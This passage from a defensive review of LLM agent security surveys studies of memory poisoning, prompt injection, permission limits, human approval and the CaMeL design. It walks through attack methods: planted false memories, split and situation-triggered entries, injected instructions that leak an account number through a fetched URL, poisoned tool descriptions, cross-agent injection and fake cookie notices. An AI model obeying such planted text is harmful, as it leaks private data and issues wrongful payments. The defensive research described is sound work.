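and stores the memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has t = 1, contact details have t = 0.1 and a plain fact has t = 0.

These values can let the software store false information. A false address from an unknown sender gets a V of only 0.1. If the model rates it as essential but completely unreliable, U is 0.6, so the software stores it. A false claim that the shop gives refunds for 90 days is classified as a fact, and its V is zero whoever wrote it. This may help explain why the middle policy still admitted 70% to 84% of the planted messages with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

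The strictest policy also requires checking whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A memory is rejected outright if the risk to the agent's behaviour is too high. A second model then checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, agents stored 15% of the planted messages on average, compared with about 98% without a policy. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, applied the checklist badly and still stored 77%.

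Torres and colleagues combined this policy with a check on retrieved memories. Before a memory reaches the agent, another model compares it with the current request and removes any instructions that came from untrusted sources, unverifiable claims by outsiders, and anything that contradicts trusted information. With both safeguards, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three stronger models, while 20% succeeded on Llama.

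The safeguards reduced usefulness only slightly. When Torres and colleagues tested one memory design on an invented working week, a 0-to-1 score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by at most 0.04. The week included genuine changes such as extended deadlines, so the test covered some of the updates that a strict policy might wrongly reject. However, the attackers didn't know about the safeguards, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

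Gao and colleagues compared 12 defences on their own benchmark. The table shows five of them. The last three columns give the share of answers that matched the attacker's aim:

| Defence | Correct answers without planted memories | Attack in one entry | Attack split across entries | Attack that waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Favouring reliable sources on recall | 94.0% | 44% | 17% | 72% |
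| Consistency check before saving | 93.7% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 93.8% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Rejecting improbable wording | 61.3% | 50% | 45% | 69% |
| Source ranking, write check and anomaly filter combined | 93.8% | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The combined defence reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but one in seven of the attacks that are triggered only in a particular situation still worked. A check before saving is applied to each entry alone, before the situation that makes it harmful arises.

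Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, but they didn't test this. Gao and colleagues ran the closest test, ranking entries by source, which hardly helped against attacks contained in a single entry. Lowering an entry's rank probably does little when it is the only one on its subject, whereas a claim split across several entries fails if any of them is missing. Recording sources seems to require a firm rule as well, such as one that no memory from a customer's letter may change a payment.

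Strict rules can also preserve outdated information. When a shop cuts its refund period, the correct new memory contradicts the old one, and a consistency check might reject the new one. The clean tests in Gao and colleagues' study showed little loss, but they weren't designed to test such corrections.

### Limits on what a call can do

Schema checks need the fewest resources of any safeguard at the call. They stop malformed requests, and a developer can add limits such as a maximum amount. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) shows how a limit on single payments can fail. An attacker who split a payment into pieces below the amount that needed approval succeeded every time under that limit, but never under a limit on the total over a period. The shop should therefore cap the total refunded per order and per day.

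Limiting an agent's permissions to its task is a stricter safeguard. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the agent still has its web tool, fetching that address can send the number to the attacker. A "fence" prevents this by withdrawing the tool as soon as the agent reads the email.

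Dongol proved that this works for every plan and for a wide range of model behaviour, provided the software permanently withdraws every tool an injected instruction could call. If the plan itself withdraws the tool, it must do so before the first untrusted text arrives, because the injected call can come at any time after that.

The fence works for summarizing, which needs no outgoing call. The shop's agent has to read a customer's message and then issue a refund, so a fence around `issue_refund` would stop it from doing its job. The proof also covers only leaks of private information. Dongol excludes tool poisoning and wrongful actions that reveal nothing private, such as a $120 refund the customer wasn't owed.

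A tool labeled "read-only" still needs limited permissions, because the publisher writes the label and nothing in it prevents the code from changing or copying data. Even when the label is accurate, a tool that only reads can still send information out. The web tool in Dongol's example only fetches a page, but the address it requests contains the account number. The shop has to enforce read-only access by giving the tool credentials that can't change anything, and it also has to restrict where the tool can connect to prevent leaks.

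In a dry run, the tool reports what a call would do without doing it. A dry run of `issue_refund` could return the amount, the delivery date and the policy it applied, and software could compare these with the current rule before paying. Making an action reversible leaves time to correct a mistake. For example, the shop could hold each card refund for an hour, though this would also delay legitimate refunds. Both safeguards are plausible, but the case for them rests more on reasoning than on trials with agents.

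### How carefully people approve

Human confirmation is the safeguard companies rely on most. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that all of them keep a person involved in security, through approvals, permission settings or written policies. It also found that automated approaches dominate the research literature but are not deployed.

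People often approve permission prompts without reading them. Before testing a new kind of prompt, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of the prompts. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but damage reports suggest the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

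*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's actions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to stop asking about could therefore stop asking about actions that the user doesn't trust the agent to take.

Better information helps, according to an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). Each version of the prompt received 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones:

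| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| A log of the agent's actions in order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts by consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the log is small enough to be due to chance.

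The better prompts also made people reject more legitimate requests, which matters when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 refunds are unsafe and employees approve requests at the rates in the table. With the conventional prompt, they would approve five or six unsafe refunds and reject about 80 legitimate ones. With the best prompt, they would approve two or three unsafe refunds and reject about 140 legitimate ones. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so people might behave differently when nearly every request is legitimate.

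Approval must also cover one exact action. In another of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the software then permits the next email, whatever it contains. A planted instruction causes the agent to send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the user's own reply is never sent. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the software blocks that email. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes recording the person's decision and enforcing it at the moment the action takes effect. It also notes that ordinary logs may keep the decision but lose the evidence the person saw. For Thursday's refund, that evidence would include the date of the policy.

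Fewer approval prompts would reduce fatigue, but they would keep users safe only if the remaining prompts covered the dangerous actions. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions when the software asked only about amounts and new payees. In 25%, the attack used an action that needed no approval. These figures depend on an assumed rate of fatigue. Narrower permissions may be a better compromise. With the new prompt in *Options, Not Clicks*, users chose a permission with a limited scope 46% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompt. Rules written in advance could also reduce the number of prompts, although *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) warns that a permission granted this way may not fit a later situation.

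### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to limit the damage even when planted text fools a model. It builds on a pattern by the programmer Simon Willison that divides the work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads. CaMeL adds a program that runs the plan and tracks data. It has four main parts:

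1. The planner sees the trusted request and the tool descriptions, but none of the untrusted text. It writes the whole plan as a short Python program before the agent reads anything.
2. The reader extracts information from untrusted text, such as a date from a letter. It can't call tools or give the planner instructions. It can only return a value, which the program stores in a variable.
3. The program attaches a record to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), this record contains the value's sources and who may read it. If the program calculates a new value from two others, the new one depends on the sources of both.
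4. Before each tool call, the program compares the arguments and their records with a security policy. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

For a refund, the planner might write:

```
order = get_order(order_id)
policy = search_policies("refund period")
limit = read_number(policy, "days allowed for a card refund")
if order.days_since_delivery <= limit:
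    issue_refund(order.id, order.price)
else:
    issue_store_credit(order.id, order.price)
```

A full plan would also reject returns after day 60. The shop has to decide whose request to trust. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but here the user is a customer who might try to get a refund she isn't owed. The shop should therefore supply the request itself, such as "handle this return under our policy", take the order number from the customer's login, and treat her message as untrusted data.

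### What CaMeL guarantees for the refund

The planner writes a program from the trusted request and the tool descriptions. Whatever untrusted text the agent then reads, its calls follow a path already in that program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. For example, if a program for handling refunds contains no email call, a letter that tells the agent to email the customer list cannot make the agent do so.

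The text x can still change the values in the program, which can change the path the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. Security policies can restrict which values may reach a call based on their source and permitted readers, but they don't establish whether those values are true.

Thursday's mistake therefore still gets through. The policy search returns the outdated passage, the reader correctly extracts 60, and the program compares it with 45 and calls `issue_refund`. The shop may require the amount to come from the order database and the limit to come from the company's own documents. The old limit is wrong but comes from a permitted source, so both conditions hold and CaMeL refunds the $120.

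To stop this, the shop needs a check on the value itself. The payment function could look up the current limit, or the security policy could require that the limit come from the current version of the document. Either check would also protect an agent without CaMeL.

The guarantee also depends on the tool descriptions in T, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) treats as trusted. The planner reads these descriptions before it writes the program, so if an attacker has poisoned one, a hostile call can become part of the plan. CaMeL therefore still needs safeguards at the registry. The same would apply to a planted memory if the developers let the planner read the memory store.

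*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found gaps in how CaMeL tracks the sources of values. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a private value is true. If the variable stays the same, an observer can infer that the private value was false, but CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as depending on that value, because the program skipped the branch that changes it. The paper also notes that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is sound. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across requests, notes that guarantees from detailed policies for individual tools depend on every policy being correct and complete.

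### Several agents, and the work lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together. In one example, a database agent returned job applicants' details along with a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the result into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the applicants' details to the attacker. No agent broke its own rules, but the planted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

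Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the program refuses to put anything derived from a tool's result into the instructions. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, without any security policies for data:

| Model | Attacks that worked without CaMeL | With CaMeL for each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
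| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a separate test on 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point for those two models. Part of the drop comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result before deciding how to use it, but CaMeL's planner needs the format beforehand, so the researchers had to add the format of every result to the tool descriptions.

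With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the amount of useful work completed and prevented no attacks, since none had succeeded without it. The case for using it with the strongest models therefore rests on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the absence of successful attacks as proof of immunity, and cite a large test with adapted attacks in which every leading model failed at least sometimes.

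Planning in advance has even greater drawbacks when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues' planner has to prepare for windows and pop-ups it can't see, so its plans contain about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in CaMeL's earlier tests. The best commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. Attackers could still steer them by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan.

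Other designs try to reduce the work lost to safeguards. FIDES lets the planner choose one action at a time but hides untrusted results from it. It also labels everything the planner has seen by trust and confidentiality, and checks these labels before a call. *APPA* lets an agent read untrusted text in a temporary copy of its session, which returns only an answer in a fixed form, such as a number. This keeps the untrusted text out of the main session, but a wrong number, such as an incorrect refund limit, can still get through.

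A design can also keep its completion rate high by handing difficult calls to a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore proposes counting the approvals as well:

human load = Σ v(τ)

Here v(τ) is the number of calls in run τ that the software can't show to be safe. An agent that completes every refund but asks an employee about each one saves the shop much less work than you would expect from its completion rate.

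### Attacks adapted to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks by adapting their attacks to each defence, as Dongol recounts.

Some defenders try to prove security instead of measuring it on known attacks. Dongol checked 25 small example agents with a proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, and either proved each one secure or found a leak. The proofs cover untried attacks, but only if their assumptions hold. The fence proof, for instance, assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call and that the attacker can't use secret data to choose when the model obeys. A company would have to show that its software meets such assumptions.

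Supporters of CaMeL reply that a defence should limit what a fooled model can do, since filters and extra training can't guarantee that the model won't be fooled. This argument holds for attacks that add a call, but not for attacks on values. Foerster and colleagues expect defences against attacks on values to remain probabilistic for agents that click on a screen. They attacked two such defences. They designed fake notices to mislead one that compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and altered pixels to mislead one that asks an independent model to confirm what the first model found.

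Developers can retrain filters on new attacks, but when Dash and colleagues tried this, the filters improved only modestly. Combining safeguards worked better in the memory studies. However, neither Gao and colleagues' combined defence nor Torres and colleagues' policies were tested against an attacker who had adapted to them, and one memory defence mentioned earlier became far weaker against such an attacker. Attacks could therefore succeed much more often than the low rates in these studies suggest.

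### Official guidance and the evidence for it

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Its 2025 list recommends filtering inputs, giving the application only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for risky actions, labeling content from outside sources, and testing with simulated attacks.

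The evidence for these recommendations varies. Researchers have repeatedly tested filters, which miss many false statements that contain no command. Experiments support human approval, but mainly when the approval prompt gives enough information. Adapted attacks defeated some defences, including marking outside content in the model's prompt. Proofs about simplified agents strongly support limiting permissions, but researchers have done little to measure how much harm these limits prevent in a working company. Simulating attacks is well supported because adapted attacks have exposed weaknesses that fixed tests missed.

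In a 2025 report on attacks against machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises designers to assume that prompt injection can succeed. It suggests using several models with different permissions or letting models reach untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. The trials of CaMeL test this idea fairly directly and support it as a way to prevent unwanted tool calls, but agents completed considerably fewer tasks with CaMeL.

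Advice on choosing and updating outside tools rests mostly on judgement. For example, the Model Context Protocol Security Working Group lists ten main risks for MCP clients, but Huang and colleagues note that the list has no testing method or experimental results. Approved lists and pinned versions are still sensible because they address weaknesses that real incidents have exposed, but no one has measured how much harm they prevent, so the benefit can't be weighed against the work they require.
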